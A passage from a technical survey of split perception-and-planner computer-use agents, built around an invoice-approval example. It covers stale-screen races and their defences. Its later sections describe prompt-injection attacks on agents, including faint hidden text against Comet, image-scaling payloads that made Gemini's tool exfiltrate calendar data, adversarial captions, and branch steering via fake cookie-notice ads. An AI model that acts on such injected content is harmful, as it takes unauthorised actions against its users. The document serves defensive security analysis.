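| Hybrid: a director, with messages between the other agents | 5.1 |
| Decentralized: agents exchange messages without a director | 7.8 |
| Independent: agents work alone and the system combines their results | 17.2 |

Independent agents had an average success rate of 37.0%, compared with 46.6% for single agents. Their failure rate was therefore 63.0% against 53.4%, or 1.18 times as high, so the 17.2 figure is not a ratio of failure rates.

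The amplification factor of 17.2 also cannot mean that a group fails 17.2 times as often as one agent. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) considers n agents that each work on a separate part of a task with the same independent chance of error. The group is then at most n times as likely to fail as one agent. Kim and colleagues tested groups of no more than four agents, so by this bound a group could fail at most four times as often. In their statistical model, the amplification factor also had no significant relationship with performance once they accounted for other measures, such as efficiency and coordination overhead.

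The results varied by kind of task. On financial analysis, where agents could research different questions in parallel, the centralized arrangement scored 80.8% higher than a single agent in relative terms. On the crafting game, where each step depends on the last, every multi-agent arrangement did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Averaged over all tasks and arrangements, the difference was close to zero (−0.3%).

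Approving an invoice is a sequential task, but Kim and colleagues' result for such tasks may not be a reason to avoid splitting the agent. They gave every arrangement the same total number of tokens, so messages between agents used up tokens that a single agent could use for reasoning. A small perception sub-agent can instead save the planner from processing every screenshot. However, the centralized arrangement limited the spread of errors because one agent checked the others' work before using it. A text-only planner is less able to do this because it can't see what the sub-agent was looking at.

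### Which model to improve

If perception errors spread through a task, a better perception model should improve the final result. *MMBench-GUI* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, July 2025) tested this by swapping parts of an agent. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model trained to operate screens, either located controls for GPT-4o, which did the planning, or did the whole task itself. Agents had up to 50 steps, and all scores are percentages.

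| Agent | Locating controls | Tasks in one application | The same tasks, Linux only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 2.9 | 9.4 | 11.6 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B alone | 64.3 | 23.0 | 29.8 |
| GPT-4o with UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Same grounding model as above | 26.6 | 22.9 |
| UI-TARS-72B-DPO alone | 74.3 | 25.3 | 31.4 |

Giving GPT-4o a separate grounding model multiplied its success rate by 2.8. Replacing UI-TARS's own planning with GPT-4o's, while keeping the same grounding model, multiplied the success rate by only 1.15. Wang and colleagues conclude that grounding was the main bottleneck.

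The two changes weren't equally large, though. Adding a grounding model gave GPT-4o an ability it almost entirely lacked, whereas UI-TARS could already plan to some extent. The ratio shows how badly GPT-4o needed help with clicking, but it doesn't establish that perception generally matters more than planning.

On Linux, the small model did better alone than with GPT-4o as its planner. Across all platforms, a larger single model, UI-TARS-72B-DPO, came within 1.3 percentage points of the pair.

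On tasks that span several applications, the pair succeeded 8.8% of the time, compared with 3.7% for GPT-4o alone and 6.0% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B alone. The planner appears to help more here, with the pair succeeding 1.46 times as often as UI-TARS alone, but part of that difference comes from how the test was run. Wang and colleagues didn't run UI-TARS on the browser tasks because it had no action for switching tabs, and its average appears to count those tasks as failures. They attribute the low multi-application scores mainly to weak memory and missing actions, not to perception.

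A planner can also improve grounding by describing the target more clearly. *CUA-Suite* (Nayak, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that PhiGround-7B, a grounding model, averaged 27.2% accuracy on the UI-Vision test alone and 36.2% with OpenAI's o3 as planner. The gain was largest for requests that identify a control by its position relative to others, where accuracy rose from 7.6% to 20.5%. On requests that describe a control's function, it rose from 37.1% to 43.8%. Nayak and colleagues attribute the improvement to the reasoning model's clearer instructions.

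For the invoice agent, this could mean turning "approve invoice 4471" into "the Approve button at the right-hand end of the row that begins with 4471". A text-only planner can write that description only if the handoff includes the table's layout. The result covers locating controls, not completing tasks, so it doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues' finding that a stronger planner added little to task success.

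Both experiments are now mainly of historical interest. Current general models such as GPT-6 Astra locate most targets by themselves, so adding a grounding model would correct far fewer mistakes. GroundCascade scores twice as high on UI-Vision as PhiGround-7B with o3. How much the perception model matters also depends on how the agent divides the work. In Foerster and colleagues' isolated design, the planner's quality mattered more than the perception model's.

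Neither experiment swapped in a model that was better at reading a status or a switch's position. Swapping in such a model would be a more relevant test for an agent that already clicks accurately.

### Split agents and single-model agents on whole tasks

On OSWorld-Verified, single-model agents score well above the split agents described so far. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.8 a score of 83.5%, more than twice the 35.3% that Lei and colleagues' pair of models reached in 2025 on an earlier version of OSWorld.

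Most of that gap probably reflects a year of progress in the models. A fair comparison would test the same planner once with the screenshots and once with only the sub-agent's reports. The closest result is the drop in OSWorld performance with Foerster and colleagues' isolated design, but their planner also had to work from a program written in advance, so the text handoff alone didn't cause that drop. The scores do show that a developer no longer needs to split an agent to get good results on short desktop tasks.

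OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim using receipts, emails, bank records and an earlier report. If it misreads a value in a receipt, the error can end up in the final claim, after work that would take a person hours.

The benchmark has two scores, which are easy to confuse. *RSIAgent* (2026) defines them precisely. Each task i gets a score sᵢ between 0 and 1, and for N tasks

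Partial = 100 × Σ sᵢ ÷ N

Binary = 100 × (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) ÷ N

If an agent scores 1, 0.9, 0.5 and 0 on four tasks, its partial score is 60% but its binary score is 25%. An invoice agent that does everything correctly except check the auto-pay switch would get a high partial score but a binary score of zero.

These results are from June 2026, with up to 500 steps per task. Every agent in the table is a single model that receives screenshots.

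| Model | Actions per step | Tasks fully completed | Partial credit | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Several | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | One | 18.5% | 49.3% | $76.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Several | 18.2% | 48.9% | $33.60 |
| GPT-5.5 | Several | 13.0% | 49.5% | $25.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | One | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22.30 |
| MiniMax M3 | One | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2.40 |

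Scores from *RSIAgent* don't belong in the same table because its tests used only 82 of the tasks in a later release of the benchmark.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 earned almost the same partial credit, but Opus completed 18.2% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 13.0%. Partial credit is therefore a poor measure of how often an agent avoids every serious mistake, which is what matters when an agent makes a payment.

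The scores also provide a rough test of the independence formula. If Claude Opus 4.8 completes 83.5% of tasks that take about 30 steps, the formula implies an error rate of 0.6% per step. On OSWorld 2.0, with one action per step, the model averaged about 190 steps. The formula predicts 32% success at that length, but the model completed 18.5% of tasks. Longer tasks give the agent more chances to make the same mistakes, and they also require it to remember more and combine information from more places.

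The errors on OSWorld 2.0 also seem to cluster. Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average. If Claude Opus 4.8 had the same independent chance of passing each one, it would need to pass about 94% of them to complete 20.6% of the tasks, as it did. Its partial score would then be near 94%, but it was 54.8%. Some of the clustering must come from differences in difficulty between tasks, and some may come from early mistakes that ruin later work, but we can't tell from the totals how much each contributes.

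*OSWorld 2.0* attributes the failures mainly to agents losing track of constraints, missing information that arrived during the task, guessing instead of asking the user and skipping verification, rather than to perception, although the agents usually carried out individual actions well. GPT-5.5 put 78% of its effort into code, files and programming interfaces, so its score depends less on reading screens than readers might expect from the benchmark's name.

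The analysis also found that recovery and repair together made up less than 7% of the activity of every model examined. The agents left most tasks unfinished, so this low figure is unlikely to mean that they made few mistakes. They probably fall far short of the 80% detection and 90% repair rates in the calculation above.

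## Screens that change between the look and the click

A perception sub-agent's report describes the screen at the moment of capture, but the agent clicks some seconds later. If the screen changes in between, the report is stale, and the agent can, for example, approve the wrong invoice even though the sub-agent read everything correctly and the planner made the right decision.

### Where the time goes

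For the invoice agent, the gap between the look and the click is a sum:

gap = capture + perception call + handoff + planning call + click

Suppose the perception call takes 1.5 seconds, the planning call 4 seconds and everything else 0.2 seconds. The gap between the screenshot and the click is then 5.7 seconds, compared with 4.2 for a single model that reads and decides in 4 seconds. If the planner asks a follow-up question about the same screenshot, a second perception call and another 4 seconds of planning increase the gap to 11.2 seconds. If the pipeline takes a new screenshot and reads the whole row again, the gap is measured from the new screenshot.

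*OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) timed two agents with separate planning and grounding models on 39 OSWorld tasks. In GTA1, planning took 75% of the time, a judge model that chose between candidate plans took 23%, and grounding took less than 2%. All three came between the screenshot and the click. Agent S2 spent 34% of its time reflecting on its previous action, which lengthens the gap between screenshot and click only if the agent then plans from the same screenshot. Late steps could take three times as long as early ones because each prompt included the history so far. The planning models, GPT-4.1 and o3, are old, so these shares may have changed.

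*Why Are GUI Agents Correct but Late?* (Dong, Qian and colleagues, 2026) traces missed deadlines to the time a model spends generating text. In the main test, a prompt to press one of three keys vanished after 650 milliseconds. When the agent generated its response after the prompt appeared, it pressed the right key in time in 21 of 42 trials. When the same model had already prepared a response to each possible prompt and only had to pick one, it succeeded in 33.

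The invoice agent could prepare in the same way. The planner would decide in advance to click "Approve" if every field has the required value and to stop otherwise. Ordinary code could then compare the final report with those values, which would remove the planning call from the gap and shorten it from 5.7 seconds to 1.7 in the example above.

Some agents save time by sending several actions per model call, but the later actions then rely on an older screenshot. In *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang et al., 2026), limiting GPT-6 Astra to one action per call raised its average time on OSWorld tasks from 127 to 183 seconds and left its score unchanged. But OSWorld's screens mostly change only when the agent acts, so this result doesn't show that sending several actions at once is safe on a screen that updates by itself, such as a live list of invoices.

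An agent can also take a screenshot too soon. Aggarwal and colleagues cut the usual delay of 2–3 seconds between an action and the next screenshot to 28 milliseconds or less. In one run, the agent opened a "Save As" dialog, received a screenshot taken before the dialog appeared, and requested a new one 5.8 seconds later. With the shorter delay, average task time rose from 89.5 to 99.0 seconds.

### How long the gap is

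Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, used software timestamps to measure the gap between capturing a screenshot and sending the mouse or keyboard event on 10 OSWorld tasks with Claude Opus 4.6. The gap averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23. With ten tasks, the average is uncertain by a second or two in either direction. Xu's agent used a single model, so these times include no separate perception call. Qian, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, found similar gaps of 4.18 to 15.43 seconds in six Android agents.

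Suppose that something relevant to an invoice changes once every ten minutes on average, at random times. The probability that it changes during a gap of 6.51 seconds is

1 − e^(−6.51/600) ≈ 1.1%

That is a small risk for one invoice, but about 11 of every 1,000 approvals would be based on outdated information. Doubling the time between the look and the click would roughly double that number.

*Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* found stale actions to be much more common than this on 100 OSWorld-Verified tasks. In 17.4% of a standard agent's steps, the action was valid when the model chose it, but the screen changed and made it invalid before it ran. This figure is inferred from pixel changes, and many of these cases probably began with a screenshot of a page that was still loading. Adding a small model that watched the screen cut the share to 8.3%. On these tasks, it did so mainly by delaying the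 next screenshot until the screen had settled, and it cancelled only 0.03 pending actions per task.

### Three kinds of change

| What changes after the capture | Example for invoice 4471 | Click at fixed coordinates | Click on the page element |
|---|---|---|---|
| The control moves | A new invoice appears at the top and pushes every row down by 40 pixels | Approves the invoice that was one row above | Still presses the button for 4471 |
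| The data change | A colleague turns auto-pay on | Approves an invoice that no longer meets the conditions | Does the same |
| The permission or session expires | The user's login times out | Does nothing, or lands on the login page | Fails or has no effect |

A click at coordinates lands on whatever is there when it arrives. Qian and colleagues give the example of a phone call that comes in while an agent is preparing to tap "Send", so that the call screen appears and the tap answers the phone.

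A click can instead target a page element by its identifier, and the browser finds the element's current position. This also avoids errors in coordinate conversion. But the identifier has to belong to the right invoice. If the identifier is "the third Approve button on the page", a new row at the top makes it point to a different invoice.

Expiry is usually the least harmful of the three, because the application rejects the action. Expiry becomes a problem if the agent treats the rejected approval as successful or keeps retrying until the account locks. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a permission prompt appears after the agent has formed its plan.

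### Ten browser agents on changing pages

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested 10 open-source agents on all three kinds of change. They built nine web pages that changed on a fixed schedule and added five cases on real websites. On one page, the agent had to buy a plane ticket only if it cost no more than $600. The price rose from $500 to $700 while the agent was planning, and the agent failed if it bought the ticket anyway.

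| Kind of change | Cases | Agents that failed every case | Agents that passed every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout, such as a pop-up or a rotating advertisement | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| Data, such as a price or the remaining stock | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| Expiry, such as a one-time password | 2 | 10 | 0 |

The three agents that coped with layout changes, Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use, all act on page elements. Midscene also reads the structure of the page but clicks at coordinates, and it failed every layout case. This suggests that how an agent clicks matters more than how it reads the page. If an element had disappeared, a click tied to that element typically failed instead of landing on something else.

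Element binding couldn't help in the ticket test, because the purchase button was still the right one and only the price had changed. The expiry cases partly tested speed, because an agent that takes too long can't log in with an expired one-time password, however carefully it checks the page.

These results show that the agents didn't check for changes, but not how often such changes cause problems in ordinary use. Jiang and colleagues set the built pages to change while the agents were planning. In two of the real-site cases, the agent had to report the current price of Apple shares or Bitcoin from a page that updates every few seconds, and an outdated price counted as a failure. Almost any agent with a gap of several seconds would fail those cases.

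### Comparing screenshots just before the click

Xu's defence needs no model call. The software keeps the screenshot that the agent reasoned from and a list of the windows open at that time. Just before a click, it takes a fresh screenshot and makes three comparisons in order:

| What the software compares | When it stops the click |
|---|---|
| A patch of 160×160 pixels around the click point | Structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images, is below 0.92 |
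| The rest of the screen | More than 0.2% of pixels differ by more than 20 of 255 brightness levels |
| The list of open windows | A new window has a word such as "alert" or "warning" in its title |

If none of these conditions holds, the software sends the click. Otherwise it cancels it, and the agent has to look again.

To test the defence, Xu ran a program that changed the screen one second after the capture. In 135 trials it displayed a banner, a dialog or a full-screen window, and in 45 it raised a hidden window over the button the agent was about to press. The defence stopped the click in all 180 trials, although no single comparison caught every kind of change on its own. Without the defence, the raised window received the click in all 45 of its trials.

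The defence added less than 0.1 seconds per action. Xu estimates that asking a model to check again would add about 5 seconds, and the screen could change during that check too. The defence raised no false alarms in 30 trials without an attack, but with so few trials the true rate could be almost 10%.

The defence did not detect changes that left the pixels the same. In another 45 trials, a transparent layer over a web page redirected the agent's click. The defence stopped one of these clicks, and only because of unrelated flicker in the browser.

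The changes it caught were large. Even the smallest banner altered 1.1% of the screen. The changes that matter for an invoice are smaller. On the 2560×1440 screen, the patch around the "Approve" button at (1224, 806) doesn't include the amount, the status or the auto-pay switch. The boxes around those three fields cover 1,920, 1,440 and 1,056 pixels. Their total of 4,416 is below the limit for the rest of the screen, which is about 7,300 pixels, so all three fields could change completely without stopping the click.

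In a table with a column of identical "Approve" buttons, the patch around the click can look the same after the list moves by exactly one row. Comparing the rest of the screen would probably reveal the shift, because the invoice numbers and amounts in many rows would have changed.

A developer could fix both problems by comparing each field in the handoff separately. The sub-agent's record already contains the positions of the invoice number, amount, status and switch, so the software can check those four areas for changes and ignore the clock in the corner.

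### Harmless changes

A strict check also stops clicks that would have been fine. In *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, which tested 49 web tasks with moving content, Xu's defence lowered the success rate from 39.5% to 33.3% with a large model and from 34.7% to 32.0% with a smaller one. The smaller model's drop is well within the variation between runs. Most of the losses came on live dashboards and short-lived notifications, where comparing pixels can't distinguish a harmless refresh from a change that matters. The developers of a competing method ran the comparison, and they used only the two screenshot checks because a web page has no operating-system windows to list.

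NightWatch uses a vision model with 0.8 billion parameters to monitor the screen while the agent works. The model answers fixed questions, such as whether a new dialog has appeared or whether the target is still in place. If confidence in an answer is high enough, ordinary code interrupts the agent's reasoning or cancels the click. The last check before a click takes about 0.25 seconds.

With NightWatch, the success rate rose to 44.2% with the large model and stayed at 34.7% with the small one. When the researchers removed the check before the click, the share of targeted actions whose target had changed rose from 3.6% to 15.9%. NightWatch helps little if the screen changes faster than the agent can decide, because each new decision is also out of date.

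Its questions also wouldn't protect the invoice agent from a change in auto-pay. They cover the target, new dialogs, errors and changes of page, and an ordinary update elsewhere on the page doesn't trigger an interruption. A developer would have to add a question about each field that the approval depends on.

### Watching the page instead of the pixels

Jiang and colleagues' own defence reads changes from the browser. While the agent plans, one monitor records added or removed elements and edits to text and important attributes. Another records changes in the size of visible elements. Just before the agent acts, the software checks both records. If either contains a change, it cancels the action and alerts the user.

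They added this defence to OpenAI's sample agent and ran each of the 14 cases 10 times. The agent failed every case without the defence, but with it, no run led to an action on outdated information. Adding a warning about page updates to the agent's prompt made no difference. The monitoring added less than 0.05 seconds per step.

The result measures how many actions were prevented, not how many tasks were completed. Cancelling the purchase of a $700 ticket is the right outcome, but cancelling an expired login still leaves the user logged out. On a page that constantly refreshes its advertisements, the agent might never act. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless changes can cause unnecessary pauses.

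Page monitoring and screenshots detect different changes. Xu's screenshot-based defence can detect another program's window on top of the browser, but a monitor inside the browser can't. Xu suggests also checking the page structure to catch transparent layers, but neither study tested the two defences together.

### The gap that remains

Even with the browser monitors, about 0.13 seconds passed between the final check and the action. Jiang and colleagues tried to hit this gap by changing the page 10 to 15 seconds after the agent looked at it, when the agent was likely to act. They succeeded in 2 of 1,000 trials with a fixed delay and 3 of 1,000 with random delays. This is rare, but an agent that makes thousands of payments would eventually encounter it.

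No check by the agent can close the gap completely, because the page can still change after the check. Jiang and colleagues propose that browsers accept an action together with a condition, such as a fingerprint of the target element, and carry out the action only if the condition still holds. They haven't built this, and it would cover only what the browser knows. If another user turns auto-pay on and the open page hasn't refreshed, the screen and the page structure both still show it as off.

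For an irreversible action, the application has to make the final check. Suppose the accounts system gives each invoice a version number and raises it with every edit. The agent reads invoice 4471 at version 17 and submits that number with its approval. In one indivisible operation, the server confirms that the invoice is still at version 17 and that the user may approve it, then records the approval. If auto-pay has been turned on in the meantime, the invoice is at version 18, so the server refuses the approval and the agent has to read the invoice again.

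The version number submitted with an approval must be the one that was current when the screen was captured. If the page refreshes itself before the click, its "Approve" button may submit version 18, and the server will accept an approval that the planner based on version 17. The agent's software should store the number at capture and submit that one, for example through the application's API.

A version check doesn't catch misreadings. If auto-pay was already on at version 17 and the sub-agent reported it as off, the version numbers still match and the server accepts the approval.

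## Hostile content on the screen and isolation of the perception model

Strangers write much of what a perception sub-agent reads, including invoices, emails, product listings and advertisements. Any of it can contain a prompt injection, which is text or imagery that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. For example, a supplier can add text to an invoice telling the agent to pay it.

Hostile content can make a false statement instead of giving an order. If an attacker adds the line "Status: Verified" and the perception sub-agent reports it as the invoice's status, the planner approves an invoice that nobody has checked. An accidental misreading can do the same damage, but an attacker chooses the error and can repeat it on every invoice.

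Splitting an agent into a perception sub-agent and a planner can make hostile on-screen text more persuasive. When software passes a web page to a model, it can mark the page's text as untrusted. The sub-agent's report comes from another part of the same agent, so a developer may not think to mark it. If the sub-agent turns a line in a supplier's document into "the invoice is verified", the planner has no way to detect that the supplier wrote it. Reporting the exact text and its position gives some protection, because software can then reject a "Verified" that appears inside the supplier's document instead of in the status column.

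### Text that people don't notice

*Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (Chaikin and Sahib, October 2025) describes an attack on Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. Chaikin and Sahib work for Brave, which makes a competing browser. Comet lets users take a screenshot of a page and ask its assistant about it. The attack put instructions on the page in faint blue letters on a yellow background, which a person would hardly notice. Comet extracted the text and passed it to the language model without separating it from the user's question, and the model treated it as commands. Chaikin and Sahib suspect that Comet used text recognition to extract the instructions, but they couldn't confirm this because Comet's code isn't public.

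Fellou, another AI browser, resisted hidden instructions somewhat better but trusted visible ones. When a user asked it to open a page, it sent the page's text to its model, and that text could override the user's request.

PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection* quotes Perplexity as saying it had fixed an earlier flaw, which Brave disclosed in August 2025. But on 22 October, a day after Brave published the screenshot attack, Perplexity's security team acknowledged that prompt injection remains unsolved. The security firm Trail of Bits audited Comet and found four prompt-injection techniques that could expose a user's private Gmail data.

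An attacker can hide text more thoroughly by making it appear only after software shrinks the image. The simplest resizing method keeps one pixel and discards its neighbours, so at half the width and height, three-quarters of the pixels a person sees never reach the model. Smoother methods blend neighbouring pixels but give some more weight than others. An attacker who knows the method can alter mainly the pixels that most affect the smaller image, so that the full-size image looks harmless and the smaller one contains instructions.

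Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) demonstrates this on Genspark, an AI agent service, and on several Google products, including Gemini's web interface and Google Assistant. In the main demonstration, a user gave an ordinary-looking image to Gemini's command-line tool, and the hidden text made the tool send the user's calendar data to an attacker. The tool didn't ask for confirmation because its connection to Zapier, a service that links applications, approved every action automatically.

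According to AllMind's *Honey, I shrunk the image and now I'm pwned*, a summary of a news report, Google acknowledged the findings but didn't class them as a vulnerability in its default, secure configuration. Google's reason was that the user has to override safety settings. Trail of Bits describes automatic approval as the default for the Zapier connection. Both accounts can be true, because a user who accepts a third party's defaults may switch off Google's protection without realising it.

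Two months before that report, Google (2025) described a notice that Gemini shows when it blocks malicious instructions in a file. Users don't see this notice if Gemini fails to detect the attack.

Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, showing users the exact image the model receives, and requiring confirmation for sensitive actions. A preview does little when an agent works unattended, so rejecting oversized images is more useful there. A hidden message would probably be harder to deliver through a screenshot than through an upload, because the attacker would have to predict how the browser draws the image and how much the software shrinks the screenshot.

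All these attacks were demonstrations by researchers. They establish that the products could be fooled, not how often criminals try it.

### Measuring how far an attack can travel

Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, developed a way to trace an attack through an agent with several models. They draw the agent as a graph in which each component is a node and each connection carries one component's output to the next. Every connection e gets a weight:

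λ(e) = E[AdvIn(c)]

Here c is the output that passes along the connection in one run, and E is the average over many runs. AdvIn(c) is the highest attack success rate that this output alone could cause if the attacker did not reach any later component directly. In a predictable environment, AdvIn(c) is 1 if a component that followed the output perfectly would carry out the attacker's goal, and 0 otherwise.

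Suppose an attacker corrupts 80% of the captions that a captioning model sends to a planner, and the planner follows the corrupted captions half the time. The connection from captioner to planner has a weight of 0.8, and the planner's outgoing connection, which carries its actions, has a weight of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

The first weight stays at 0.8 even though this planner acts on only half of the bad captions, because a more compliant planner would act on all of them. A developer can therefore measure the captioner once and reuse the number with different planners. If the weight is lower after a component than before it, that component is filtering out part of the attack.

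Wu and colleagues tested agents with 200 attack tasks on copies of an online shop, a classified-ads site and a forum. The attacker was an ordinary user who could change either one piece of text or one image of their own. The image took up less than 5% of the page, and the changes were too small for a person to notice. The attacker's goals included making the agent misreport a price, choose the attacker's product or post a comment.

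These are the results with GPT-4o as the planner, which also received the screenshot:

| What the attacker changes | Who writes the captions | Corrupted captions | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Not part of the attack | None | 40% |
| Image | A captioner with public weights | 92% | 31% |
| Image | GPT-4o itself | 38% | 19% |
| Image | Nobody | None | 10% |

The agent was three times as vulnerable to a doctored image when it used the separate captioner as when it had no captions. Part of that difference comes from the captioner's public weights, which let the attacker calculate which pixels to change. To attack GPT-4o, the researchers had to tune the image on other models and hope that the effect carried over. The weights of Nemotron 3 Nano Omni and similar perception models are also public, but this experiment doesn't show how easily an attacker could fool them.

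GPT-4o acted on about a third of the corrupted captions (31 ÷ 92), but it could check them against the screenshot. A text-only planner doesn't see the screenshot, so its rate might be closer to the 92% ceiling.

The paper's headline figure of 67% is for the older GPT-4V under the same captioner attack. Wu and colleagues guess that GPT-4o did better because it was trained to prioritise trusted instructions over untrusted text. Both models are now old. The test also favours the attacker in one respect, because the researchers chose tasks that an agent could solve without interference and started each run on the page with the hostile content. The rates therefore apply only after an agent has met an attack.

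Simple defences did little to stop the attacks. Telling the planner to trust the image over the text and ignore hostile instructions did not help, and neither did telling it to stop whenever it noticed an inconsistency. Having GPT-4o paraphrase untrusted text lowered the attack success rate only from 31% to 27.5%.

A consistency check worked much better. GPT-4o wrote its own caption for each image on the page, and its caption replaced the original if the two conflicted. This reduced successful attacks to nearly zero, but 70% of the pages had more than 10 images, each of which needed another model call. An attacker who knew about the check could also target GPT-4o's captions. The weight of that connection was 0.38 in the earlier test, so up to 38% of such attacks might succeed with one known method, and a better method could raise that limit.

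A checker can make the agent less safe. In another test, an evaluator model reviewed each attempt and could order a second one. When the evaluator received clean captions, attack success fell from 31% to 25%. When the attacker corrupted the evaluator's captions too, attack success rose to 36%, because the evaluator accepted more hostile actions and gave misleading advice when it rejected some harmless ones.

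### A planner that hostile text cannot reach

The defences above rely on a model to recognise an attack. The isolated design of Foerster and colleagues instead keeps everything on the screen away from the planner, including the results of the functions its program calls. For invoice 4471, the prewritten program would run like this:

1. The interpreter asks the isolated vision model to summarise the screen. A separate model call compares the summary with a condition such as "the invoice list is open" and returns "OK", "fail" or "unknown".
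2. If the list isn't open, the program takes the branch that opens it and checks again.
3. The program checks the status and the auto-pay switch in the same way. If both conditions hold, it asks the vision model to find the "Approve" button for invoice 4471.
4. Another model call checks that the vision model's explanation matches the request. If it does, the interpreter clicks the returned coordinates and checks whether the screen changed.

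Suppose a note on the invoice contains an instruction to email the company's supplier list to a stranger. The isolated model may copy the instruction into its summary, but the planner never reads the summary, and the program has no step that sends email. The guarantee that untrusted content cannot add actions to the agent's plan is called control-flow integrity.

### What isolation costs

To help the planner anticipate pop-ups and wrong starting pages, Foerster and colleagues added detailed instructions to its prompt. These tell it to observe the screen, verify each assumption and only then act, and they include routines for common obstacles such as cookie notices. The table shows the percentage of OSWorld tasks that the isolated agent completed, with GPT-5 as the main planner:

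| Vision model | Tasks | One attempt | Within three | Within five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, without the planning method | 60 | 6.7 | 18.3 | Not tested |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 60 | 41.7 | 58.3 | 65.0 |
| OpenCUA-32B | 60 | 36.7 | 58.3 | 66.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60 | 38.3 | 55.0 | 68.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, on tasks it had solved alone | 109 | 28.4 | 52.3 | 56.9 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, on all scorable tasks | 339 | 15.0 | 22.7 | Not tested |

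The planning method raised the success rate within three attempts from 18.3% to 58.3%. Both figures are for isolated agents, so the 40-point gain reflects better planning, not isolation.

The 60 tasks are those UI-TARS had solved in one attempt without isolation. The isolated agent failed more than half of them on its first attempt.

The scores for three and five attempts count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, but a real agent might already have approved the wrong invoice in an earlier attempt. With a 41.7% success rate per attempt, three independent attempts would solve about 80% of the tasks. The agent solved only 58.3%, so it often failed the same tasks repeatedly.

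This matters for the paper's two main claims about usefulness. The reported 57% of a frontier model's performance comes from Claude's five attempts, and on a single attempt the agent kept only 28%. The claimed 19% improvement for a small model comes from comparing three isolated attempts with one ordinary attempt. With one attempt each, the isolated agent solved 51 of the 339 tasks and UI-TARS alone solved 60.

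Foerster and colleagues conclude that the planner matters more than the vision model. After five attempts, the three vision models in their main comparison scored within 3.3 percentage points of each other, although one was a 7-billion-parameter model and another was Claude. When they kept UI-TARS as the vision model and changed the planner, success ranged from 4 of 17 tasks with Kimi K2 or DeepSeek-R1 to 12 with GPT-5. Weaker planners left out fallback branches or had no strategy for complex applications.

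The conclusion fits this design, in which a missing branch can end the task, but the test is narrow. UI-TARS could already handle all 60 tasks, so better vision had less room to help. The planner comparison covers only 17 tasks and depends on repeated attempts. On the first attempt, GPT-5 solved 3 tasks, while Grok-4 and Gemini 3 Pro each solved 5. The result therefore doesn't conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that grounding limited an ordinary agent whose planner could hardly click.

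The isolated agent used 1.88 times as many tokens as the same agent without isolation. A variant that called the planner again at every step, while still hiding the screen from it, used 29.6 times as many.

### Branch steering

The isolated vision model still reads hostile content, and the interpreter acts on the model's answers. An attacker can't add a step to the program but can try to influence which branch it takes or where it clicks. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. Preventing it requires data-flow integrity, the guarantee that untrusted content cannot determine which planned branch runs or set critical values.

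The main example uses an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice. Most plans for web tasks include a routine for closing such notices. When the program queries the vision model for the button's position, the model returns a position inside the advertisement, and the click opens the attacker's site. Control-flow integrity still holds, because the planner wrote every step.

One of the two checks the researchers tried compares the vision model's answer with the DOM. It flagged six of ten attacks that used standard banners, where the page's own code labels the advertisement. It fails with a more flexible format that lets advertisers write the code inside the banner, because the DOM then also describes the advertisement as a cookie notice.

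The other check uses a second vision model, from a different company, to judge whether the answer fits the screenshot. It flagged five of ten attacks that used the flexible format. The second model has to tell fake cookie notices from real ones, and it also raises false alarms. On 17 harmless tasks, it raised three and the DOM check raised four, nearly all caused by real cookie notices. Adding the second-model check increased token use to 6.57 times that of the unprotected agent.

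A subtler attack got past both checks. The researchers altered the pixels of a banner on a medicines website so that the vision model chose a link to a particular drug instead of the list of natural products. The link was real, the DOM was accurate and the model gave a plausible reason that fitted the task, so neither check found an obvious problem. The researchers used the weights of UI-TARS to design the banner and demonstrated the attack on only one page.

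Foerster and colleagues point out that serious harm is harder to cause than a wrong click. For example, an attacker can divert a bank transfer only if the agent's plan already includes one, and must deceive the vision model at least twice, about the recipient and about the confirmation button. The invoice agent is easier to exploit because its plan already ends in an approval and the invoice names the payee. If auto-pay is off, one false "Verified" is enough to exploit it.

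### Limiting what each branch can do

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) adds limits that don't depend on recognising an attack. Its system, COBRA, keeps the isolated design, but the planner also gives each branch a list of permissions, including which websites it may contact and which operations it may request, with which values. A branch's permissions expire when the program leaves that branch.

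Ordinary software enforces the list by checking HTTP requests, which browsers use to communicate with websites, and calls to tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to services. The request a click triggers shows what the click will do, which can't be determined from coordinates such as (1224, 806).

To limit operations within a website, COBRA needs a description of them that the user has approved. Without one, it can limit only which websites the agent contacts. For the invoice agent, the difference would be as follows:

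| What hostile content makes the vision model do | Request that follows | With an approved description | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return a position inside an advertisement | Open a page on an unlisted site | Blocked | Blocked |
| Return the "Approve" button for invoice 4417 | Approve invoice 4417 | Blocked | Allowed |
| Report a forged "Verified" for invoice 4471 | Approve invoice 4471 | Allowed | Allowed |

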